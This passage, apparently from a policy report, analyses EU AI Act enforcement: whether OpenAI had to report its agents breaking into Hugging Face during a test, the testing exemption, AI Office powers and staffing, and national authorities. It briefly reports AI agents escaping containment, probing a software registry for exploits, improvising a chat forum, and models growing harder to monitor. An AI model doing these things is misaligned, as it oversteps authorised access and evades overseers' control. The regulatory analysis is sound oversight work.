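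Even so, the Commission relied on what OpenAI chose to tell it. In *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, noted that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible. Until 2 August the AI Office could ask follow-up questions, but OpenAI was free to ignore them.

### Which incidents a developer has to report

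OpenAI did not report every incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes two that it left out. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. Independent researchers described the other in September, saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May and looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. The AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report.

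Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what counts as a "serious incident", and the Act's definition fits these events poorly. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The drafters were thinking of AI systems such as medical devices. A break-in at a software company qualifies only if it seriously harms property, and agents chatting on a website almost certainly do not qualify.

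The Code goes further and requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches linked to their models, normally within five days of learning about them. OpenAI signed the Code, which probably explains why it reported the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear when OpenAI first knew that its own models were responsible, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadline. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act did require a report in this case but may not in future ones.

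The Commission has tried to make reporting easier. It published a template and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. In early September it warned developers to take the duty seriously. But a company that reports only its worst incident, as OpenAI seems to have done, can still argue that it followed the law.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

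The main legal dispute about the incident arose because it happened during a test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

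Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems or models from the Act "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The exemption must therefore be considered separately for the two models involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was already released and available in Europe, as the Digital SME Alliance points out, while the other model was more capable and unreleased. The wording of the exemption seems to exclude GPT-5.6 Sol, since a company cannot test a model "prior to" a release that has already happened. OpenAI had to secure that model, assess its risks and report serious incidents, whether a customer or its own staff were running it.

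Unreleased models are a harder case. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, shows that the problem goes beyond Article 2(8). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release, and the Act defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. On this reading, an unreleased model has no provider and carries no duties, however dangerous it is.

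Article 55 gives the Commission some support. It requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, and the reference to development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with its main training run, and the Code calls for signatories to assess risks from that stage onwards. But guidelines and a voluntary code cannot widen a regulation, and a court could easily read "development" as covering only models that eventually reach the market.

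Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it probably doesn't help the Commission, even though the models reached the real world. The Act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately to gather data outside a laboratory, and OpenAI was trying to keep its models in the laboratory.

So the exemption probably did not cover the released model, but may have covered the unreleased one. The Commission can ask how OpenAI tested the unreleased model and what went wrong if the company later sells it in Europe, but may never be able to if OpenAI only uses it internally. The commentary in Huxiu also reports that outside experts found staff had noticed unusual communications between models during tests in May and let the training continue. If that is right, the warning signs appeared during training, the stage where the Act is weakest.

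### Can the Commission fine OpenAI for July?

The break-in happened before the Commission had the power to fine model providers. The Commission almost certainly cannot fine OpenAI for the break-in itself, for the same reasons that protect an employer from fines for breaking the AI Act's bans during their first months.

If a breach continued after 2 August, the period after that date can count towards a fine. This would apply if OpenAI's risk assessments were inadequate in July and still inadequate in September. It would also apply if the RubyGems incident had been serious enough to report, because OpenAI's failure to report it would have continued well into the period when fines were possible. This may be why the Commission later asked what the companies had changed since the incidents, as well as what had happened.

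By comparison, the investigation itself was delayed only slightly. The Commission sent its first formal requests to model providers about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and the lack of powers explains only the first twelve days of that gap. The effect of the planned year without powers is harder to measure. If the AI Office had had its powers from August 2025, it could have asked developers how they kept dangerous tests away from the internet, but nobody knows whether it would have thought to ask.

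### The four powers

Christoph describes the Commission's powers as an escalating sequence. The table adds what the Commission is known to have done with each power by early December 2026.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Since August 2026 |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it, including source code | None |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
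| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission can evaluate a model if the documents do not show whether the provider complies. It can also evaluate one to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It can appoint panel members to do the testing, which matters because few people outside the companies know how to evaluate a frontier model.

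Before demanding access or ordering measures, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, using a procedure similar to one in EU competition law. Christoph sees this procedure as a way to get results without years of litigation, provided the promises are specific. If the AI Office accepted a vague promise, other developers would learn that it prefers to avoid confrontation.

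The Commission can impose a fine without going through every earlier enforcement step. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request can be enough. Christoph puts the 3% ceiling at more than €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. An order to take a model off the market could cost a developer even more, although the Commission would need strong evidence to defend it in court.

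### The first requests for information

Reports disagree on when the Commission first used these powers and on how many companies it contacted. The best-supported date is Monday 24 August 2026, which Mätzler gives for the requests. Euractiv reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time. The commentary in Huxiu gives 29 August, but that cannot be when the requests were sent, because Euractiv had reported the news three days earlier.

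The confusion over numbers comes from merging two sets of questions. According to Euractiv, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the security questions did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. She did not name the recipients.

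The security questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. None of the questions was specific to the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Office seems to have started with a general check-up, as Christoph had recommended in May, rather than waiting for something to go wrong.

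The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a simple request is the milder of two kinds. A company can ignore it without committing an offence, but may not give misleading answers. The AI Office appears to be following a similar approach. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company does not reply, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

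Questions about the summer's incidents came later, in October, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Office had first reviewed documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that relays the Euronews report. This is a small example of what the new powers changed, since in July the Commission would have had to make do with those documents.

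By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If those reports are right, a developer's own records will gradually become less reliable evidence of what its models are doing, which is a problem for a supervisor that works mainly from records.

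The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Stanciuc. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption for research. Lawyers had already questioned in October whether the Act covers such research, so the first formal case may depend on what "prior to" means in Article 2(8).

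The Commission moved at about this pace under the Digital Services Act. The largest platforms' duties under that law began in late August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X that December. Two years later it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the law. If the AI Office moves at the same pace, the first fine against a developer would come around the end of 2028.

### Too few people?

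In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. The AI safety team had 38 and the team for regulation and compliance had 34. These team sizes explain most of the different figures in circulation. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted the evaluation unit. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses developers' safety practices, was probably counting the compliance team when she said about 35 people were working on enforcement. A case against a large developer requires both the safety and compliance teams, which together have 72 people.

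Thirty-eight people is a small staff for the job. That is fewer than five for each of eight large developers (the six signatories named above, xAI and Meta), and the office supervises many more providers. Slovenia's data protection authority, which serves a country of about two million people, has 45 staff. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but cannot impose fines, already had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Christoph adds that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

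The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Some of the new staff would have to work on the AI systems that the AI Omnibus added to the office's remit. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable, because an employee can describe a test that the company never reported. Public complaints are riskier because they can overwhelm a small office. The number sent to the European Data Protection Supervisor rose fivefold in a year.

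Staff numbers probably matter less for the AI Office than for a data protection authority, because the office does not have to handle tens of thousands of complaints and the risks it most needs to watch are concentrated in a few companies. Touzet likewise told Soares that the office should spend its limited resources on the few providers with the most capable models. But those providers can afford the best lawyers and pay the best engineers several times what the Commission can. One contested investigation could occupy much of the safety team for a year.

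### Pressure from both sides

Critics in Europe mostly want the Commission to move faster. Days before the powers took effect, the Digital SME Alliance complained to Soares that Europe's response to the break-in had been "silence". SaferAI and other groups had urged the Commission to use its powers early, and Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. In early October, an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also criticised the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That complaint carries some weight because it came from an ally.

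In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain organised an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the member states' governments meet. Those who joined them included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results.

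The second demand seems more useful. The AI Office needs evidence to impose a fine, and so far it has collected only answers to questions. It has no known evaluation of its own to compare them with. A first evaluation under Article 92, even of a model that nobody suspects, would show whether the office can evaluate models.

Pressure from Washington works against enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences, Soares reports. Most of the developers that the AI Office supervises are American. Outsiders cannot tell whether this pressure has slowed any case, but a Commission that expects retaliation has a reason to prefer dialogue to fines.

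Virkkunen maintains that enforcement is already under way. In October she said that the Commission would "take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. Before the powers began, a Commission official had told Soares that the plan was a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The two statements are compatible as long as the companies cooperate. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may require it to choose between the two approaches for the first time.

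## What missing national supervisors mean for frontier models

Marcelin notes that only the Commission supervises models, so a country without an AI authority may seem to matter little for frontier models. When the AI Office sent its first information requests to developers in August 2026, only about eleven of the 27 member states had designated both kinds of authority, and the gaps elsewhere made no known difference.

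This is right about the models themselves, but most people use a frontier model through a product, such as a chatbot, a coding agent or a tool that sorts job applications. A national authority normally supervises the product if the model's developer did not make it. National authorities also supervise nearly all the companies and public bodies that use such products, including those that use the developer's own chatbot.

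### What still depends on national authorities

The division is awkward when a fault could lie in either the product or the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a complex allocation of authority over agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment agent on another company's model, and the agent starts rejecting older applicants in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply. The cause may be the model, the firm's instructions or both. A national authority has to investigate the agent, but only the AI Office can investigate the model.

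Article 75 of the Act connects the two investigations. If the national authority cannot finish its work because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to get that information. The AI Office must then hand over whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The AI Office also learns from the request that a model may be causing trouble in a product the Office does not supervise. In a country without an authority, nobody can make the request. The procedure covers only high-risk systems, so it would not help with an unlabelled deepfake even in a country that has an authority.

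Enforcement against prohibited uses depends even more on national authorities. An employer could upload recordings of staff meetings to a general chatbot and ask it to rate everyone's mood. The AI Office can ask the chatbot's developer what safeguards it has against this, but the employer is the one breaking the ban and answers to a national authority.

The European Commission calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to effective enforcement. Under Article 85, they go to "the relevant market surveillance authority", which for most AI systems is a national one.

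### What the AI Omnibus moved to the AI Office

According to *Regulating AI Agents*, before the AI Omnibus the AI Office had some market surveillance powers over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. How much more power it should get was contentious. The Council of the EU (2026) listed the division of competences as one of five political topics for the talks of 28 April, nine days before the provisional agreement.

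The final text makes the AI Office the exclusive supervisor of two groups of systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. The first group is systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, so a developer cannot change its supervisor by moving its chatbot to a subsidiary. The second is systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search among these services.

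Four kinds of system in the first group stay with national authorities, according to the European Union's Official Journal text:

- systems related to the products in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys
- systems for critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III), such as a safety component in a power grid
- systems that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide, to the extent that Article 74(6), the rule on financial supervisors, covers them
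- systems for the administration of justice (part of point 8 of Annex III), such as a tool that helps judges research the law

The third exception covers systems that a police force or bank provides, and it matters only if the same organisation or group also made the underlying model, which few of them do. If a frontier developer sells the police an analysis tool built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the police.

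Point 8 of Annex III also covers systems intended to influence elections. The exception mentions only justice, so the AI Office still supervises election systems that come from the model's own developer. The exceptions don't apply to the second group, so, as the text is worded, even an AI system in a regulated product would come under the AI Office if it were part of a very large platform.

The Commission's complaint page describes these limits less precisely. As PPC Land points out, the page omits the exception for police, border agencies and financial institutions. It also lists all of point 8 as excluded, so someone with a complaint about an election system could wrongly conclude that the AI Office won't take it.

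### The new powers and the help they require

The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, and the Omnibus sets out how it may use them. It can ask for information by simple request or by binding decision. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can also order a company to explain a system or keep documents, make a company's promises binding, and charge a company that broke the rules for the cost of the investigation.

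The AI Office can fine these companies for breaking any provision of the Act that applies to them, even one for which Article 99 lists no fine, such as the AI literacy duty. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

The AI Office doesn't have to use these powers. An early Council draft required it to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, but a later draft only allowed it to, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The final text also says "may". This discretion makes sense for an office with fewer than 40 people in its safety team, but it means that the office may not pursue a case even when it falls within its remit.

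Some of the procedural rules are unfinished. The rules for cases about models entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how a developer must give access to its model, how the Commission appoints outside experts and how a fining case proceeds. The rules for cases about AI systems, which cover access to the case file and limitation periods (five years under the Omnibus), were still a draft in November. The AI Office can probably open an investigation without them, but a company it fined would have an extra argument in court.

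The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information. This matters because a company under investigation can see much of the file. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, in cases about models, the Commission should assess for each document whether the need to disclose it outweighs the harm to whoever supplied it.

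On-site inspections still depend on national bodies. The AI Office must inform the national market surveillance authority before an inspection. If a company refuses entry, the national competent authority must help, calling the police if necessary. Where national law requires a court's permission, a national judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive. When the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national authority must assist it.

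A Council of the EU working paper compares this assistance to assistance under competition law. The comparison is a little optimistic, because every member state has had a working competition authority for years. In a country without an AI authority, the AI Office could still impose daily penalties on a company that refused an inspection, but it is unclear who would help its officials enter the premises.

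The lack of national supervisors is a mostly theoretical problem for the largest developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta have their European bases in Ireland, which named its authorities on time. Mistral AI is the exception. Its head office is in France, where the law on AI authorities was still a draft in June 2026.

### One deepfake, two supervisors

Suppose an advertising agency uses a chatbot to make a realistic video of a local doctor recommending a fake cure, which the doctor never did. The video circulates in a country with no AI authority, without a visible label or a machine-readable mark. The chatbot's provider should have added the mark, and the agency, as the deployer, should have disclosed that the video was a deepfake.

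In the first version of the case, the same developer makes the chatbot and the model it runs on. The doctor can complain through the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, an online form available in any official EU language. She has to give her name and the country where the incident happened. The AI Office can then demand the developer's documents, order it to add the marks and fine it, so the missing national authority makes little difference here.

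But even when the chatbot is the frontier developer's own, the AI Office can supervise only the developer. It can't act against the agency, because the agency isn't part of the developer's corporate group. Nobody in the country can order the agency to label the video or fine it under the AI Act.

In the second version, a small local company offers the chatbot and pays to use the same developer's model. The AI Office has no power over this chatbot, even if the video is identical.

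| Step | Chatbot from the model's developer | Chatbot from a small company |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the complaint | AI Office | Nobody in the country |
| Demand the provider's documents | AI Office | Only an authority in another country where the chatbot is on the market |
| Order the provider to add marks | AI Office | Only an authority in another country where the chatbot is on the market |
| Fine the provider | AI Office: up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | An authority in such a country: up to the lower of the two amounts |
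| Make the agency label the video | Nobody in the country | Nobody in the country |

If the doctor complains to the AI Office anyway, it will tell her the case is outside its remit. With her consent, it may pass the complaint to the national market surveillance authority, which doesn't exist, or to a body that protects fundamental rights. All 27 states have listed such bodies, so a data protection authority might receive the complaint.

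However, the Omnibus weakened that fallback. Under the amended Article 77, a body that protects fundamental rights requests documents kept under the AI Act from the market surveillance authority, which collects them from the company where necessary. If there is no market surveillance authority, the data protection authority has only its powers under other laws. It could investigate how the agency used the doctor's face and voice, but probably not the missing machine-readable mark.

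If the small company also sells its chatbot in Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur can investigate it, and a correction it orders there can apply across the EU. The doctor could complain to the German authority, since Article 85 isn't limited to residents. But if a company sells only at home, its chatbot would have no supervisor.

The AI Office could still ask the developer what it says about marking to companies that build on its model. The developer might also cut off a customer that ignores the rules, although the marking duty doesn't require it to. It may help more if the developer marks everything its model produces, because videos from the small company's chatbot will then carry the marks too, unless somebody removes them. Gao reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. OpenAI uses two kinds of mark, one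 in a file's metadata and one hidden in the content.

The outcome would differ if the video were sexual. The ban on sexual deepfake generators covers systems that are intended to make such videos, or that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is higher, but the supervisors are the same, so the small company would still have no supervisor in its home country. In many countries, however, making or sharing such a video is also a crime, which the police can investigate without an AI authority.

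### What reaches the AI Office

The example concerns one complaint, but the larger question for the oversight of frontier models is how much the AI Office learns about what they do after release. The table shows which reports reach the office directly and which depend on a national authority.

| Information | First recipient | If the country has no authority |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office | Still arrives |
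| Complaints about a developer's own systems or AI in very large platforms | AI Office | Still arrives |
| Complaints about a model from companies that build on it | Commission | Still arrives |
| Anonymous reports from people who work with developers | AI Office | Still arrives |
| Serious incidents with a developer's own high-risk system | AI Office | Still arrives |
| Serious incidents with another company's high-risk system | National authority, which informs the Commission | No recipient |
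| Complaints about other companies' systems, or about users | National authority | No recipient |
| A national authority's suspicions about a system that the AI Office supervises | AI Office, through the single point of contact | Nobody to send them |

The direct channels cover a lot, but each has limits. Companies that build on a model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report a developer that withholds technical information or breaks other rules for models. According to PPC Land, they must give their names, and the developer can see the file. A start-up that depends on one supplier will probably hesitate to complain about it.

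The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to the providers that the AI Office supervises. Members of the public have no formal channel for complaints about a model itself, because the general complaint form does not cover model providers' duties.

Incident reports about high-risk systems hardly matter yet, because the rules that define those systems apply only from December 2027. After that, if a hospital or employer discovers that a product built on a frontier model has caused serious harm, the product's provider must report it to the authority of the country where it happened, and that authority must inform the Commission. If the country has no such authority, the provider has nobody to report to, and the Commission won't be informed through this route.

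The Omnibus reverses the reporting order for a developer's own high-risk systems. The developer reports to the AI Office, which informs the authority of the country where the developer or its representative is based. If an American developer has its representative in Ireland and its hiring tool harms applicants in Estonia, the AI Office must tell the Irish authority. The provision does not require it to tell Estonia, even if Estonia has an authority by then.

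National authorities can also improve the information the AI Office gets about the systems it supervises. An authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request setting out the facts and the provisions involved. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. The Omnibus sets no such deadline for an individual's complaint. A person who sends the AI Office a screenshot will rarely know which rule the developer has broken, but a national authority could combine fifty such complaints into one documented case.

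### How much oversight is lost

The lack of national supervisors probably matters little for the gravest risks. Developers must tell the AI Office directly how they test their models, protect them against theft and deal with serious incidents, and a new authority in Sofia or Zagreb would add little. The AI Office's small staff and its reliance on what developers disclose limit oversight much more than the missing national authorities do.

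The Omnibus also narrowed the gap for everyday use, because the best-known chatbots run on their developers' own models. Before August 2026, people in a country without a national authority could have had nowhere to complain about these chatbots. The gap still covers everything that other companies build on frontier models and nearly everything that organisations do with those models.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the Act's institutional resilience as adequate because the Act has several layers of supervision, so if one national authority fails, "others may compensate". This reasoning holds for a product sold in several countries, but not for an agency or employer that uses AI in only one, and it becomes less convincing when many authorities are missing at once.

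The AI Office is most likely to miss a pattern of small failures. A model's safeguards might fail when users phrase a request in a certain way, and ten companies' products built on it might then produce the same kind of fraud or dangerous advice. No single case would count as a serious incident, and each company might blame its own software. National authorities would be well placed to notice the similarity, because they receive minor complaints as well as serious ones and report to the Commission every year.

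Language makes the lack of a national authority a bigger problem, because safeguards tend to be less reliable in languages with little training data. The countries with no authority in June 2026 included Bulgaria, Croatia and Estonia, whose languages few people elsewhere in the EU speak. If a safeguard failed only in Estonian, authorities in other countries would be unlikely to notice. The AI Office accepts complaints in Estonian, but only about the systems it supervises.

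There is little evidence on how often any of this happens. The Commission does not appear to have published how many complaints the AI Office has received, which countries they came from, or how many it had to turn away. There are also no good public figures on how much of Europeans' use of frontier models goes through other companies' products. The Omnibus has closed most of the gap if that share is small, but a large part of the gap remains if most business use works this way.

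The incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt that national authorities would have warned the AI Office early. The company under attack, independent researchers and the developers themselves revealed the known cases, and no national AI authority is known to have played a part. But this is weak evidence, because the incidents happened during developers' own tests or involved their own agents, where a national authority would have had little to observe, and most of the authorities that existed had only just received their powers.

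## Ways to prevent or shorten the gap

Lawmakers who expect a regulator to be late can postpone the duty, keep it but withhold fines, assign enforcement to an existing body, or name a temporary regulator. They can also let people sue, or press governments harder to appoint a regulator. Governments have tried all of these in some form, though not always for AI. The options differ in how much of the duty goes unenforced, who bears the burden of the delay, and whether a government gains by being late.

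### Postponing the high-risk rules

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gave two main reasons: governments were late in designating authorities and certifiers, and companies still lacked guidance, compliance tools and harmonised standards. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows these standards, which are technical specifications. The Commission argued that applying the rules before these were all in place would raise costs and slow innovation.

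The Commission proposed that the rules start after a transition period, which would begin once it had formally confirmed that standards or other support were available. It also proposed 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates on which the rules would apply, even without that confirmation. Parliament and the Council dropped the confirmation condition and kept the latest dates. Under the final text, the Commission is to have the support measures ready in time.

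Fixed dates are easier to plan for and harder to influence. In a letter published by epicenter.works, 31 civil society groups complained that industry had largely caused the delay in standards and was also calling for a pause. Under the Commission's trigger, slow work on standards could have delayed the start of the rules until the latest date.

The trigger depended on standards and guidance, and would have let the high-risk rules start in a country with no supervisor. This suggests that missing standards and guidance were a bigger reason for the postponement than missing authorities, and that the EU might have postponed the rules even if every government had named its authorities on time.

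Late governments still benefited, because their largest task under the Act was postponed by at least a year. Before the Commission proposed this delay, the civil society groups had described a vicious circle in which talk of a pause makes governments hesitate, since a change in the law could waste their work, and their lateness then becomes an argument for the pause. The groups had asked the Commission to put pressure on the governments instead.

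The Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million. It made no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. That reason is hard to accept for the new dates, since the savings estimate does not count the harm that faulty hiring or credit systems could do during the delay. A hiring tool launched during the extra 16 months may also never have to meet the rules, because of the exemption for systems already on the market.

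The EU's late extension of its deadline also put companies that had prepared early at a disadvantage. The EU separated the AI Omnibus from a larger package so that it could take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It took effect six days before that date. The law firm notes that the extra time does not materially reduce the work, but companies that had waited could spread the cost over a longer period.

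### Colorado's moving start date

Colorado postponed its AI law even though the law had a regulator from the beginning. The state passed it in May 2024 and gave enforcement to the attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Legislators could not agree on a revision in 2025, and in a special session that August they only moved the date to the end of June 2026.

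Meanwhile, the AI company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Department of Justice joined the suit in April 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The legislature then replaced the law before it took effect. Lawmakers introduced the new bill on 1 May and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to another law firm, Proskauer.

The replacement starts on 1 January 2027 and drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. A company must tell people when it uses an automated tool that materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. If the outcome is bad for them, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

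Colorado's bill to replace its AI law passed by 57 votes to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other. KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) quotes its main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, as saying, "Everybody lost and everybody won." The original law never applied to anyone. As of 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the new law's start date.

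Colorado and the EU both weakened their AI laws while delaying the start dates. Delay gives opponents time to ask for changes, but the same opposition may have caused both the delay and the weakening, so the two cases do not prove that delay leads to weaker laws.

### Keeping the duty but holding back fines

In September 2025, South Korea's government rejected calls to suspend the duties in its AI Basic Act and instead promised a grace period on fines, according to *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* (Yoo, 2025). The act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires companies, among other things, to tell users about AI in advance and label generated content. The science ministry, which enforces the act, is delaying fines for at least a year.

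The ministry has also suspended most investigations. Digital Today reports that the ministry will investigate only cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage. The US government's International Trade Administration describes the same policy more loosely, as a general deferral with exceptions. A scathing analysis of the policy published by IAPP quotes ministry documents as seeking an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", which is about right for ordinary breaches.

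The pause in investigations probably matters more than the pause in fines. According to PYMNTS, the maximum fine for failing to label generative AI is 30 million won (about $20,400), a small sum for a large company. Companies can also be fined for refusing an inspection or violating a corrective order (Cooley, 2026), but they have little opportunity to do either while the ministry isn't conducting inspections.

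Korean companies can put questions to a ministry support desk, unlike companies in a European country that has no authority to ask. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reported that the desk had received 461 online questions by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency. The answers evidently did not settle everything, since eight months after the law took effect companies were still unsure how to label content and which systems count as "high-impact", a category similar to high-risk in the EU.

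The ministry is revising its criteria for high-impact AI. It aims to finish in January 2027 and publish them by the middle of that year, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If the grace period ended after exactly a year, fines could begin before companies had seen the new criteria. The ministry may therefore extend the grace period, which is set at "at least" a year.

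A year-long grace period without fines would reward EU governments that are late in setting up a regulator less than postponing the duty does. The duty would still bind companies, so employees and competitors could rely on it in court, and the fixed end of the grace period would give governments a new deadline. But a grace period only makes sense where a regulator exists, because companies in a country without one would get the year without fines but no support desk.

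### Using an enforcer that already exists

A legislature can avoid delays in appointing a regulator by naming an existing body in the law. American states often choose the attorney general, who already has lawyers, investigators and powers under consumer protection law. Colorado did this in both versions of its AI law, as did California in its law on frontier models.

A law can name an enforcer that is not yet ready to enforce it. The Colorado Attorney General's office must adopt rules before 1 January 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The office filed a draft on 11 August and took comments until late October. It had held back rules for the original law while the legislature rewrote that law, so companies will have little time to study the final rules. Davis Polk writes that the new law takes effect only if the rules are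 finished by then, but the attorney general's page gives the date without that condition.

Enforcement will probably start leniently, since the attorney general has said that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement does not bind later decisions and leaves the key words undefined. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or another form of grace period.

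Companies have a fair complaint about the late rules. However, until 2030, Colorado's law already gives them 60 days to correct a breach that can be corrected, unless it was knowing or repeated. Adding a binding grace period would bring Colorado close to the Korean model and prevent the attorney general from acting on a serious case. EPIC and other consumer groups used the same consultation to ask for stronger rules.

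A court can also stop an enforcer from acting. On 27 April 2026, in the xAI case, a federal judge accepted a joint request from the company and the attorney general to pause enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order covers any law that replaced the original in that legislative session. It bars enforcement over violations that happen up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. As worded, the order protects that conduct permanently, because it depends on when the violation happened, not on when the attorney general opens a case. If the court has not ruled by January, the new law could begin with its own enforcement gap.

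Existing enforcers can also lack expertise. New York City gave its hiring-software law to an existing consumer agency, which missed most of the potential problems that state auditors later found. Using an existing enforcer avoids the wait for a new institution, but it needs money and specialists as much as a new one does.

The EU could use this design more than it has. For example, the AI Act could have named data protection authorities, which every member state must have, to supervise emotion scoring at work. This would have left governments less free to organise their own administration, and most of those authorities already say they are short of staff.

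### A stand-in until the government acts

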